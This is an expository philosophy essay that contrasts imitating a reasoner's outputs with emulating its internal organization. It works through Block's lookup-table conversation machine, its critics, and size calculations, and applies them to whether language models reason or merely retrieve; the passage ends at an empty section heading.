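# Two Senses of Simulated Reasoning: Copying the Outputs and Copying the Organization

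## What "simulated reasoning" can mean

In the debate over whether a machine that gives a reasoner's answers is itself reasoning, "simulated reasoning" can mean two things. In behavioral imitation, a system reproduces a reasoner's outputs for given inputs, whatever happens inside it. In organizational emulation, a system reproduces the pattern of cause and effect among the reasoner's internal parts that leads to the answer. Philosophers and cognitive scientists worked out this distinction long before anyone built a language model. It has become pressing because some people now say that such models "only simulate" reasoning, while others argue that a mind would survive a move from neurons to silicon, and the two camps may not mean the same kind of simulation.

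Three machines could each multiply two whole numbers below 100, such as 47 and 36, in a different way. The table machine stores all 10,000 pairs, from 0 × 0 to 99 × 99, with their products. It looks up 47 × 36 and prints 1,692. The schoolbook machine works through the digits as a child does on paper: 6 × 47 is 282, 30 × 47 is 1,410, and the sum is 1,692. The adding machine stores no multiplication facts. It runs a program that the philosopher Ned Block uses in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* to show how a capacity can break down into simpler ones. The program starts with 0 in an answer register and 36 in a counter. As long as the counter is above zero, the program subtracts 1 from it and adds 47 to the answer register. After 36 rounds, the answer register holds 1,692.

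Someone who sees only questions and answers cannot tell these machines apart, even after trying all 10,000 pairs. Damage would reveal that they work differently. A misprint in the table spoils only one product, whereas a fault in the schoolbook machine's carrying spoils every product that needs a carry. The machines also differ outside the original range. The table has no line for 112 × 36, but the other two machines need only larger registers to compute it.

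### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report on what it would take to scan a brain and run it as software, borrow their vocabulary from computing. A simulation, in their usage, mimics outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics, "at some suitable level of description". A footnote gives a stricter version. Describe the original system by an internal state x, a rule f that updates the state from one moment to the next given the input I, and a rule g that turns the state into an output O:

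x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The imitating system has a state X and rules of its own, F for updating and G for output:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The second system simulates the first if the same inputs, from a matching starting state, lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. (The footnote's inequality in fact bounds the gap between the internal states x and X. Taken literally, that would tie the insides of the two systems together from the start and remove most of the contrast, so it is better to go by the wording, which is about outputs.) The simulation is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Write φ(x) for the imitator's counterpart of the original's state x. The condition is then

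F(I, φ(x)) = φ(f(I, x))

If the imitator starts in the counterpart of the original's current state and takes one step, it ends in the counterpart of the original's next state.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that in an emulation the similar outputs must not come from the form of the output rule, G. This condition is needed because a large enough G can make almost any update rule, F, look right from outside, as the multiplying machines show. When the adding machine works out 47 × 3, its state (counter, answer) runs through (3, 0), (2, 47), (1, 94), (0, 141). The update rule computes the answer, and the output rule only reads off the second number. In the table machine, the state stays at (47, 3) and the output rule is the entire table.

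The relabelling clause keeps the definition from being too strict. For example, the adding machine could be built with decimal gears or with binary switches. The number 47 would be a set of gear positions in one and the pattern 101111 in the other, but each register state of one would correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the additions would proceed in step. Emulation is also always relative to a target. The adding machine does not emulate a person doing long multiplication, as the schoolbook machine does, but it would be a good emulation of someone who counts up in 47s.

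Even this is probably too strict a standard for a brain. Networks of as few as three neurons can become chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the original and the copy grow until the two behave differently. But brains are noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done.

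### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists ran into the same problem when they began writing programs as theories of human thought. *Analogy and Functional Equivalence* (1973), a draft chapter about a program that conversed like a paranoid patient, cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1968 work for two terms that became standard. A model and a person are weakly equivalent if their inputs and outputs are indistinguishable. The deeper the match extends into their internal processes, the closer they come to strong equivalence. The draft illustrates the difference with three short programs that reverse the list A B C D. One steps along the list and puts each symbol at the front of a new list. Another measures the list's length and copies symbols across by position. The third calls itself repeatedly on the rest of the list.

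PARRY, a program of the same type, was actually tested for weak equivalence. Dawson (2013) reports in *Mind Body World* that forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with human patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. It would be rash to infer that PARRY had a patient's thought processes, because tests on conversation are evidence for weak equivalence only. *Analogy and Functional Equivalence* does not make that inference about its own program.

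Definitions of the strong kind differ slightly. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, holds that a program cannot count as strongly equivalent to a mental process unless there are independent grounds for the basic operations it runs on. Dawson summarizes the resulting standard as the same input-output function, computed by the same algorithm, on the same architecture (the stock of basic operations from which the algorithm's steps come). The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a definition that nearly repeats the footnote on emulation. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure passes between two states, the other passes between their counterparts.

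The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought that the difference between copying a system's outputs and copying its organization often does not matter if the outputs never differ. His example is a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for 6. One rule that fits is (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. Another ends in + (2n − n) instead of + n. Flanagan would accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller replies that the two rules are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer goes through, so they cannot both be true. Accepting both does no harm if the aim is to predict the next output, but Buller is surely right if the question is how the computer gets its answers, which is what anyone asks who wonders whether a system is reasoning.

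Evidence about how a system reaches its answers is harder to get than evidence about the answers themselves, but psychologists can get it from a procedure's side effects, such as how long it takes. Dawson gives the example of a sealed calculator that takes a little longer over 9 × 2 than over 9 × 1, and longer again, by the same amount, over 9 × 3, which suggests that it multiplies by repeated addition. Errors also help, since people who forget to carry are probably working column by column. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference, so they were apparently scanning to the end even after they had found it. One therefore cannot assume that people use the efficient procedure,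 and a program that stops when it finds the digit may be a worse model of a person even if it is better engineered.

Timing and errors aren't proof, because a table could store a delay or a plausible mistake beside each product and reproduce them as additional outputs. A surer method is to intervene by changing an internal state, such as the number in the adding machine's counter halfway through a calculation, and see whether the answer changes as it would if the machine were following the supposed procedure.

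### Why the level of description matters

"The same organization" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how finely to divide the system. The 1973 draft on paranoia asks, "What is to count as a point and what are the levels?" The adding machines with gears and with switches go through the same steps when described as registers that hold whole numbers, but not when described digit by digit, because decimal and binary addition carry at different places. Block says that two multipliers with identical outputs, one working in decimal and the other converting to binary and back, are not computationally equivalent. That is correct at the level of digits but need not be at a coarser level.

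The choice of level connects the two senses of simulation. If a whole system is treated as a single part, with nothing said about its inside, organizational emulation is just behavioral imitation. Something similar is true of the smallest parts in a description. Block calls a component primitive when the question of how it works belongs to another science, such as electronics. His example is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Only the behavior of a primitive component matters, so a gate made of switches is as good as one made of a cat, three mice and some cheese. Emulating a system at a given level therefore means imitating the behavior of each part at that level and keeping the connections between the parts.

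A finer description can also reveal lookup inside something that looked like reasoning. The schoolbook machine needs 6 × 7 to compute 6 × 47, and the natural way to supply it is a small table of one-digit products. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, illustrates the point with an ordinary calculator. Physics explains why its printing is faint, but we need to know its algorithm to explain why it takes longer to compute logarithms of large numbers than of small ones. It may be especially quick with the logarithm of 1 because somebody stored that answer in advance. One device may retrieve some answers and compute others, so it usually makes more sense to ask whether it does a particular task by lookup, at a particular level of description, than whether the whole machine is a lookup table.

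There is no settled way to choose the level of detail. Pylyshyn starts from two mistakes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in their work on human problem solving. If a model's steps are too coarse, the real problem solving may happen inside one of them, and the model leaves out what it was meant to explain. If the steps are too fine, single moves look arbitrary because a higher-level plan determined them. Pylyshyn's own rule is that a basic step must contain no further thinking, though he admits that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being basic.

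Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a brain could be modeled, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected that an emulation would need a level between 4, networks of spiking neurons, and 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells. Any such choice assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that the larger-scale dynamics do not depend on the fine detail underneath. Logic operations in a computer are separate in this way from the details of the currents that carry them, but turbulence in a fluid has no such separation. If brains resembled turbulence, no model that left out the smallest scale would be an emulation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, uses "causal organization" for the pattern of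 interaction among a system's parts, apart from what they are made of, and likewise allows that a system has such organization at several levels at once.

### Systems that work the answer out another way

An adding machine works out a product instead of looking it up in a table, but it does not emulate a person doing long multiplication at any level of description that shows the steps. Such a system has an alternative organization, meaning that its internal processing arrives at the answer without retrieving it or copying the human method. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines Martians whose behavior nobody can tell from ours. They trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists from both planets then compare notes and find that the mechanisms underlying human and Martian behavior are very different. It would be odd to conclude from this that the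 Martians had never been thinking.

Block needs that concession because his best-known argument concerns a machine that looks up every reply in a conversation, and critics can ask whether it is chauvinist to demand that an intelligent machine process information as we do. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he replies that he objects to the machine because its way of processing information is unintelligent, not because it differs from ours. "It does not do it the way we do" and "it is only retrieving answers" are therefore separate charges that need separate evidence. The phrase "mere imitation" conflates them, because the table machine and the adding machine both match the schoolbook machine's outputs without sharing its organization.

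Language models are the systems for which this is now a practical question. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and starting again. The probabilities come from a neural network: many layers of simple arithmetic governed by weights, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure nudges the weights so as to lower the quantity

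−Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Further training usually follows, on sample conversations, on people's ratings of answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check. In this standard recipe the score depends on what the network puts out. It contains no term for how the network got there, so a network that retrieved 1,692, one that carried digits and one that did something no schoolchild has ever tried would all get the same credit for it.

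## A machine that looks up every reply

Scoring a model in training only on its outputs resembles an older philosophical view that producing the right outputs is all there is to being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks this view with an imaginary machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His own position, which he calls psychologism, is that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently.

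Block was the first to work out the argument, but the idea of such a machine is older. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), traces it to a casual remark in 1956 by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy and Claude Shannon had already reached a conclusion like Block's, that a definition of thinking must take into account "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

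### From Turing's test to a definition

In the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine, and then has to say which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. The behaviorist version of the idea defines intelligence as passing the test.

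Block repairs this definition before he attacks it. A machine might pass by luck or fail because of a blown fuse, so the definition should require a disposition to pass rather than a single result. The judge is a bigger problem, because a strict judge might reject a genuine thinker for its machine-like style and a lenient one might accept almost anything. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, scans for key words and gives stock responses to each. If the user mentions a father, it may ask what else comes to mind when the user thinks of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. At a 1991 contest in Boston where Block was a referee, five of ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human.

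He therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody could say without circularity what makes a series of replies "sensible". This is a large concession to behaviorists, whom critics usually attack for being unable to specify the behavior they mean. His last repair replaces the disposition with a capacity, since an intelligent person who is paralyzed or playing dumb can fail to answer sensibly. On the improved definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal replies to any sequence of verbal inputs, including the replies the system would give to questions nobody asked.

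The standard objections to behaviorism do not apply to this definition. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine perfect actors who show pain they don't feel. Pain behavior is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. An unintelligent being that pretends perfectly to be intelligent is much harder to imagine, because the pretending itself seems to take intelligence, but Block's machine is meant to be one.

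### The machine and a toy version

Block calls a string of sentences typable if a human typist could type them one after another within an hour. There are finitely many typable strings, because there are finitely many keys and typists have a top speed. He calls a typable string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party, say the second, makes sense throughout. He interprets this broadly, so a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the first sentence is "Let's see you talk nonsense." He imagines a large and clever team of programmers listing all the sensible strings and recording them on tape.

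The machine then needs only a search routine. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

A second version uses a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge could make next, and so on. Block suggests they imitate a specific person, such as an aunt whose nephew has brought her to the teletype room to answer silly questions. In Block's later retelling, she is Aunt Bubbles. She answers "Explain general relativity" with "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge next types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

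In a toy version, the judge can type only two sentences, "Explain general relativity" and "What does your nephew do?", and the conversation ends after two exchanges. The programmers have to write six replies.

| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Relativity | Ask my nephew, he's the professor. |
| Nephew | He teaches physics at the university. |
| Relativity, then relativity | I told you, ask my nephew. |
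| Relativity, then nephew | He's a professor, as I said. |
| Nephew, then relativity | That's his job, not mine. |
| Nephew, then nephew | Physics, dear. You asked me that already. |

The left-hand column can leave out the machine's own replies because, as McDermott points out, the judge's remarks determine them. A third exchange would add eight entries. The machine only matches the judge's remarks to a line and prints the reply beside it, yet even this toy version gives an impression of memory and mild impatience. The fourth line contains "As I said" because a programmer looked at the first line and wrote a reply to fit.

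The table can also store timing. The 1981 paper's Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott gives every stored reply a schedule that fixes when each character appears. The argument doesn't depend on typing, either. Our senses can tell apart only finitely many patterns of light, sound and pressure in a given time, so Block thinks a table could also run a robot. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a man called Jones and a twin whose every movement comes from a table covering 150 years of possible inputs. Jackson had named such a machine "Blockhead" in 1993.

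The full table would be far too large for anyone to build. Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible, since a definition of intelligence should hold in every possible case.

### What Block concludes

The machine has the capacity the improved definition requires. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and most people who hear how it works agree. He concludes that the capacity to give sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

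Block's conclusion allows an intelligent system to work differently from humans. He illustrates this with Martians whose behavior matches ours but whose psychology differs, and he compares the difference to a series of engineering decisions. Someone who wants a machine to draw inferences from English sentences could write rules that apply to English directly. Or they could first translate the sentences into a logical notation, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. If Martians and humans differ in a great many choices of this kind, neither species has a better claim to be thinking. Psychologism has to exclude only the machine's method of looking up replies in a table, and it can leave any number of other ways of producing behavior open, including the Martians'.

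Turing may not have held the view that Block refutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* notes that Turing took success in the game to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and so did not offer it as a definition. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's complaint that the table is a problem for Turing only if he meant his claim to hold in all possible worlds, when he needed it only in the actual one. This seems right as a defense of Turing, because an hour of good conversation can be excellent evidence of thought in a world where nobody can build the table. But the conversation is then evidence of something separate from it, the processing that normally produces such conversation.

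Block says little about what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He defends his brevity by arguing that one needs no theory of life to reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive. This is fair enough as a refutation, but it provides only one clear case of too little richness and no way to measure richness in an unfamiliar machine.

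Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson go further, starting from the difference between playing good chess and being good at chess. Someone with a chart of grandmasters' answers to every position would play well without being good at chess, and the chart could become useless if a single rule changed. (The experts could prepare for changed rules too, but the chart would have to be even larger.) They trace the machine's defect to how its states depend on one another. A thinker's later thoughts depend on the content of earlier ones. In the tree, the judge's remarks determine which entry comes next, but no earlier entry affects what that entry contains. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe determines that the cook will read the second, but not what the second contains.

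If someone changes "professor" to "astronomer" in the first line of the toy table, the machine will tell the judge that the nephew is an astronomer and then answer the next question with "He's a professor, as I said." If someone could change the real aunt's belief about her nephew's job, both answers would change. The diagnosis is more useful than "richness" because it gives us an intervention we could try on other systems.

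### Whose thinking is it?

Block says that the lookup machine's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers, because a programmer thought of each reply as a reply to that very conversation. If the machine makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of their colleagues came up with it. Block does not assume that a machine can have no intelligence of its own just because programmers made it. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he says, they will presumably give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own, as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with it.

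A two-way radio also emits sensible replies if there is an intelligent person at the other end. Block admits the likeness but points out that the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the test began. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly, while the radio has neither that capacity nor intelligence. This difference matters because Block's argument requires a system that has the capacity but lacks the intelligence.

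McDermott doubts that the distinction holds up. Suppose an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answers the judge over a line. Everyone would call that cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors, one for each thing the judge might type next, record their answers in advance, and the judge hears the recording that fits. Then the actors work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree of possible conversations before the judge begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine. He therefore disqualifies any table that people have written, because it would merely transmit their thoughts with a delay.

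Block's criterion separates the last case from the earlier ones. In the earlier cases, the actors still hear the judge's remarks because they need to know which branches to continue. In the last case, they hear nothing. But if the tree were one layer short of complete, the actors would hear just one remark, and it is hard to believe that a single remark could matter so much.

Block's argument does not need the programmers. In a footnote he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, in which case there would be no one whose thinking it could transmit. He explains that the machine is unintelligent because its replies are mere echoes, and "mere" is the important word because the machine's processing is of the most elementary kind. The programmers' work accounts for why the machine nevertheless looks intelligent, or chance does if the machine arose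 by accident.

McDermott allows that a table might come about by accident, but he describes another origin that is more damaging to Block's argument. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving conscious experience aside. A computer that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could turn the program into an enormous table that behaves the same way. McDermott regards the table as an optimized version of the program, and he argues that anyone who credits the program with beliefs should credit the table with them too.

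But a transformation that keeps the outputs need not keep whatever made the program intelligent. One could run the adding machine on all 10,000 pairs of numbers and print the results. Addition would have produced the table, but a person who used it to find 47 × 36 would not be adding. McDermott can reply that his table could keep more, with an entry for every state the program passes through and not only for its answers. The table would then match the program state for state, as emulation requires, but only if each complete state of the program counted as a single unit. Inside the program, one record of the nephew's job might affect thousands of later replies. The table has no such shared part, only thousands of separate entries that agree with one another. It emulates the program at a level of description too coarse to include the parts of the mind, so I don't think McDermott has shown that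 the program's intelligence must carry over.

### Has the word changed its meaning, and is the test too short?

Block's critics can also say that people ordinarily judge intelligence by performance, and that he has simply added a condition about what happens inside. He answers with a story about chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and so on. He seems to be a genius until we find out what he is doing. We then stop calling him a genius, without changing what we mean by the word. The ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance may be misleading when it only copies someone else's.

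A critic could ask Block what he would say if humans turned out to process information the way the machine does. Block compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist would have to admit that God would then exist, but this is no reason to believe it now. Likewise, if humans did work like the machine, and "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do when they think, Block would have to call the machine intelligent. But common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology give strong reason to doubt that humans work this way.

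A better objection concerns the length of the test. The programmers have to know it in advance, so a judge who could continue indefinitely would eventually reach the end of the tape. Block first replies that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none for five hundred. The critic can answer that death and boredom are only interferences, and that a person with unlimited memory and enough motivation could continue indefinitely, whereas any particular table would still run out of entries. The adding machine and the multiplication table differ in the same way for numbers above 99.

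Block accepts the difference and says that the critic has now adopted his position. Describing what people could do with unlimited memory requires separating the mechanisms of memory from those of language and motivation. That means describing how the system works inside, which behaviorism was supposed to avoid. His reply succeeds against the behaviorist, but it also concedes that the table's behavior would reveal what it is over a long enough run.

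### Is the fault in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, Block has not shown that internal processes matter to the concept of intelligence, and his example even supports a form of behaviorism. Ben-Yami appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

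This works only if the machine's linguistic behavior differs in some way from an intelligent person's. The sentences on the screen don't differ within the hour, because Block stipulates that the machine has a sensible reply to everything. Someone who understands the word "book" can also fetch one, but so could a robot whose table covered fetching books. A more promising difference is that the machine has nothing to say after the hour. A behaviorist could count what a system would do in longer tests as part of its behavior now, and reject this machine on those grounds. But that makes intelligence depend on how much tape there is. If the programmers extended the table to cover two hours, the machine would get through the longer test and seem no closer to thinking.

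One could also say that the machine only prints sentences that would be answers or jokes if a person had typed them. This is plausible, but it describes behavior by its cause. As Block points out, the motions of someone throwing could, with a different mental cause, be a dance to shake off ants. If "answering" requires the right sort of cause, then the difference in behavior between the machine and a person is just a difference in internal processing. Ben-Yami's reply does not succeed for the hour-long test Block describes. It is more persuasive as a reminder that people usually discover bad processing through bad behavior, and that a judge with enough time and freedom would reach the limits of any table.

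### Echoes and systems trained on human text

The complaint that a language model only gives back what people have written is much like Block's complaint that his machine's replies are echoes. The people who wrote the training text, like Block's programmers, finished their work before the conversation began and never see the question. Much of the model's fluency comes from their writing. The developers who write sample conversations for further training are even closer to Block's programmers, because they also think up particular replies to particular remarks.

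The analogy breaks down because a person has already fitted a reply to every possible conversation in Block's machine, whereas the people who wrote the model's training text were writing to somebody else, about something else, or to nobody in particular. If a user types a series of remarks that no one has typed before, neither those writers nor the developers have considered the right reply. The model must therefore do some of the work that the programmers did for Block's machine. It might do this well or badly, and by a method that deserves to be called reasoning or by one that does not. For example, it might find a similar passage and change the names, which is more than Block's machine does, but perhaps not much more.

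The fact that a language model was trained doesn't tell us whether the finished network solves problems or retrieves their answers. Block accepts learning machines as intelligent in their own right, but the machine he describes is itself equipped with mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The learning procedure that adjusts a language model's weights is not part of the finished network, and such a procedure could in principle fill a lookup table.

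The human origin of a text also doesn't show whether the system producing it understands it. A student who repeats a proof from a textbook may understand every step, while Block's accidental machine understands nothing, even though it has no author to echo. McDermott notes that one of the tables that could arise by accident would settle mathematical conjectures by printing a proof or a counterexample. Such a table would produce proofs that nobody had ever thought of, so even a new proof does not strictly exclude lookup. In a real system, though, the stored proof must have come from somewhere, and a proof that nobody had written cannot have been copied whole from the training text, so the system must at least have put it together.

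A single model may echo stored text in one reply and not in the next. If a user asks for the opening lines of a famous poem, the model should retrieve them. But almost certainly no one has written down the sum of two random forty-digit numbers that a user asks it to add.

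## How large the table would be, and whether a language model could be one

Forty-digit numbers can form about 10^80 different pairs, which is close to the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could add such numbers by reading the sums from a complete table. Block faces a much bigger number in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he considers the objection that nobody could build his conversation machine. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful and that an hour's test has room for a hundred. The number of possible strings is then

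(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

Each extra sentence multiplies the total by 10^15, a kind of growth known as combinatorial explosion. The tree version of the machine is smaller, because only the judge's fifty sentences create branches, but it still has (10^15)^50, or 10^750, paths.

The table's size does not affect Block's argument against the behaviorist definition of intelligence, because that argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Block also has a reply to anyone who treats the behaviorist view as a scientific law instead. Such a law would be part of human psychology, but the limits on how much a tape can store come from physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tape could fit inside a skull while people went on thinking exactly as they do now. The machine would then reply sensibly without intelligence in a world with our psychology, so the supposed law would be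 false.

Block is less convincing when he suggests that a smaller version might be physically possible. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or imitate someone who gets bored and stops listening. They could also combine a few trees with tricks like ELIZA's. But Block admits that such reductions only delay the explosion in size, since the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

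### Excluding the table by definition

A behaviorist could instead change the definition of intelligence. Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with an amendment that defines it as the capacity to give sensible replies in a way that avoids "exponential explosion of search". A search explodes exponentially if, for example, each additional step in the task multiplies the resources needed by ten.

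Block says that this concedes his point. Under the amended definition, two systems could give the same replies to everything, yet only one would be intelligent because the other used an explosive method. This is a form of psychologism that places a minimal condition on the processing. He also thinks the condition is unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cut-down table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our own methods may work only on problems that are short enough.

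The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block's machine grows explosively in size but not in search time, since walking down a tree takes only one step per remark. A proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek fits this better. As McDermott describes it, they would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. This condition still concerns something other than behavior, but one can check it without knowing how the program works.

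### How long a real table could keep talking

Shieber accepts that Block is "right in principle" and that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still be overwhelming statistical evidence that the machine is not using a lookup table, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long the test would have to be. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. Every second of talk therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. Suppose that a store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them, and that each conversation needs at least one bit. The longest test the machine can pass,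 in seconds, is

t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7

Shieber is generous about density. He allows one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10^-35 meters long.

| Storage | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only as far away as signals can travel in time | about 27 seconds |
| A one-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
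| A one-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

More storage helps so little because the time the machine can last grows only with the logarithm of its storage. A universe with ten times the radius would have a thousand times the volume, but the machine would last just 0.6 seconds longer.

Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is no objection to the claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. That is right if "sufficient" means good enough in our universe. Block's refutation of the behaviorist definition survives, because Shieber treats conversation only as evidence about the processing behind it. Excluding a table also doesn't show that whatever remains is intelligent. Shieber said in 2007 that he had answered only Block's argument and that another might succeed. His limit also applies only to a machine with a reply to everything the judge could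 say. A machine that covered only likely remarks would need far less storage and would work until the judge said something unlikely.

McDermott reaches the same conclusion about size by counting typed remarks. A remark of 500 characters, with 95 characters to choose from, could take about 7 × 10^988 forms. Most are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 10,000 common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves about 3 × 10^367 possible remarks at a single point in the conversation, while the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 Planck volumes. He puts the tree for fifty exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes. His own figures multiply out to 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A few kilobytes would record the machine's current place in the tree, so most of the space would be taken up by the replies, or by the circuits needed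 to generate them.

McDermott therefore insists that anyone who appeals to the table must mean the whole table. Suppose the judge types, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A programmer could merge these branches by storing the name in a register, a labeled memory location, and copying it into later replies. McDermott forbids this because a program with enough such devices is no longer a table. He thinks anybody who shrank the table to a feasible size would have to solve real problems in artificial intelligence, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a change of topic.

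This doesn't affect Block's logical point, but it undermines the popular idea that a large enough bag of tricks could obviously pass the test. It also counts against his suggestion of a hybrid machine. Changing the name in the register changes every later reply that uses the name. The aunt's table had no such shared record, so even one register gives the program a little of the organization that Block's machine lacks.

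### The same count for a language model

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

A complete table would need an entry for every possible prompt. In *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical paper on how such models produce their outputs, Yetman (2025) says they have billions or trillions of parameters, or weights. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits, so the model has room for about a trillion one-token entries. That is enough to cover all 10^10 two-token prompts, but not all 10^15 three-token prompts.

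The table would still be too large for a language model if it left out gibberish prompts. If 1,000 tokens make about 750 words, and each word carries five bits as in Shieber's calculation, around 10^1130 prompts remain. Yetman mentions that networks can encode more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition might let a network hold a larger partial table than one would expect, but no encoding can fit 10^1130 independent entries into 10^13 bits.

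The count rules out a complete table, but the model could still contain a partial one. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take up about 1,000 parameters, so a trillion parameters could store roughly a billion answers. People's questions are far from random, so a billion answers might cover a large share of them. Finding out whether the model stored a particular answer requires tests designed to detect memorization.

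A system could also interpolate, filling the gaps between stored items. A multiplication table might list 47 × 36 = 1,692 and 48 × 36 = 1,728 but have no line for 47.5 × 36. Someone could take the number halfway between the two products and get the correct answer, 1,710, without multiplying 47.5 by anything. This works because products change evenly from line to line. Interpolation would be useless for deciding whether a number is prime, since the neighboring entries don't indicate the answer.

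A language model could also be a collection of shortcuts. Yetman describes a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to accept any conclusion made up of words from the premise. By that rule, "the doctor paid the lawyer" implies "the lawyer paid the doctor". The shortcut gave good results on common test sets but failed on examples chosen to defeat it. A system that uses it neither looks up a stored answer nor works out what follows from the premise.

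### The lookup-table hypothesis

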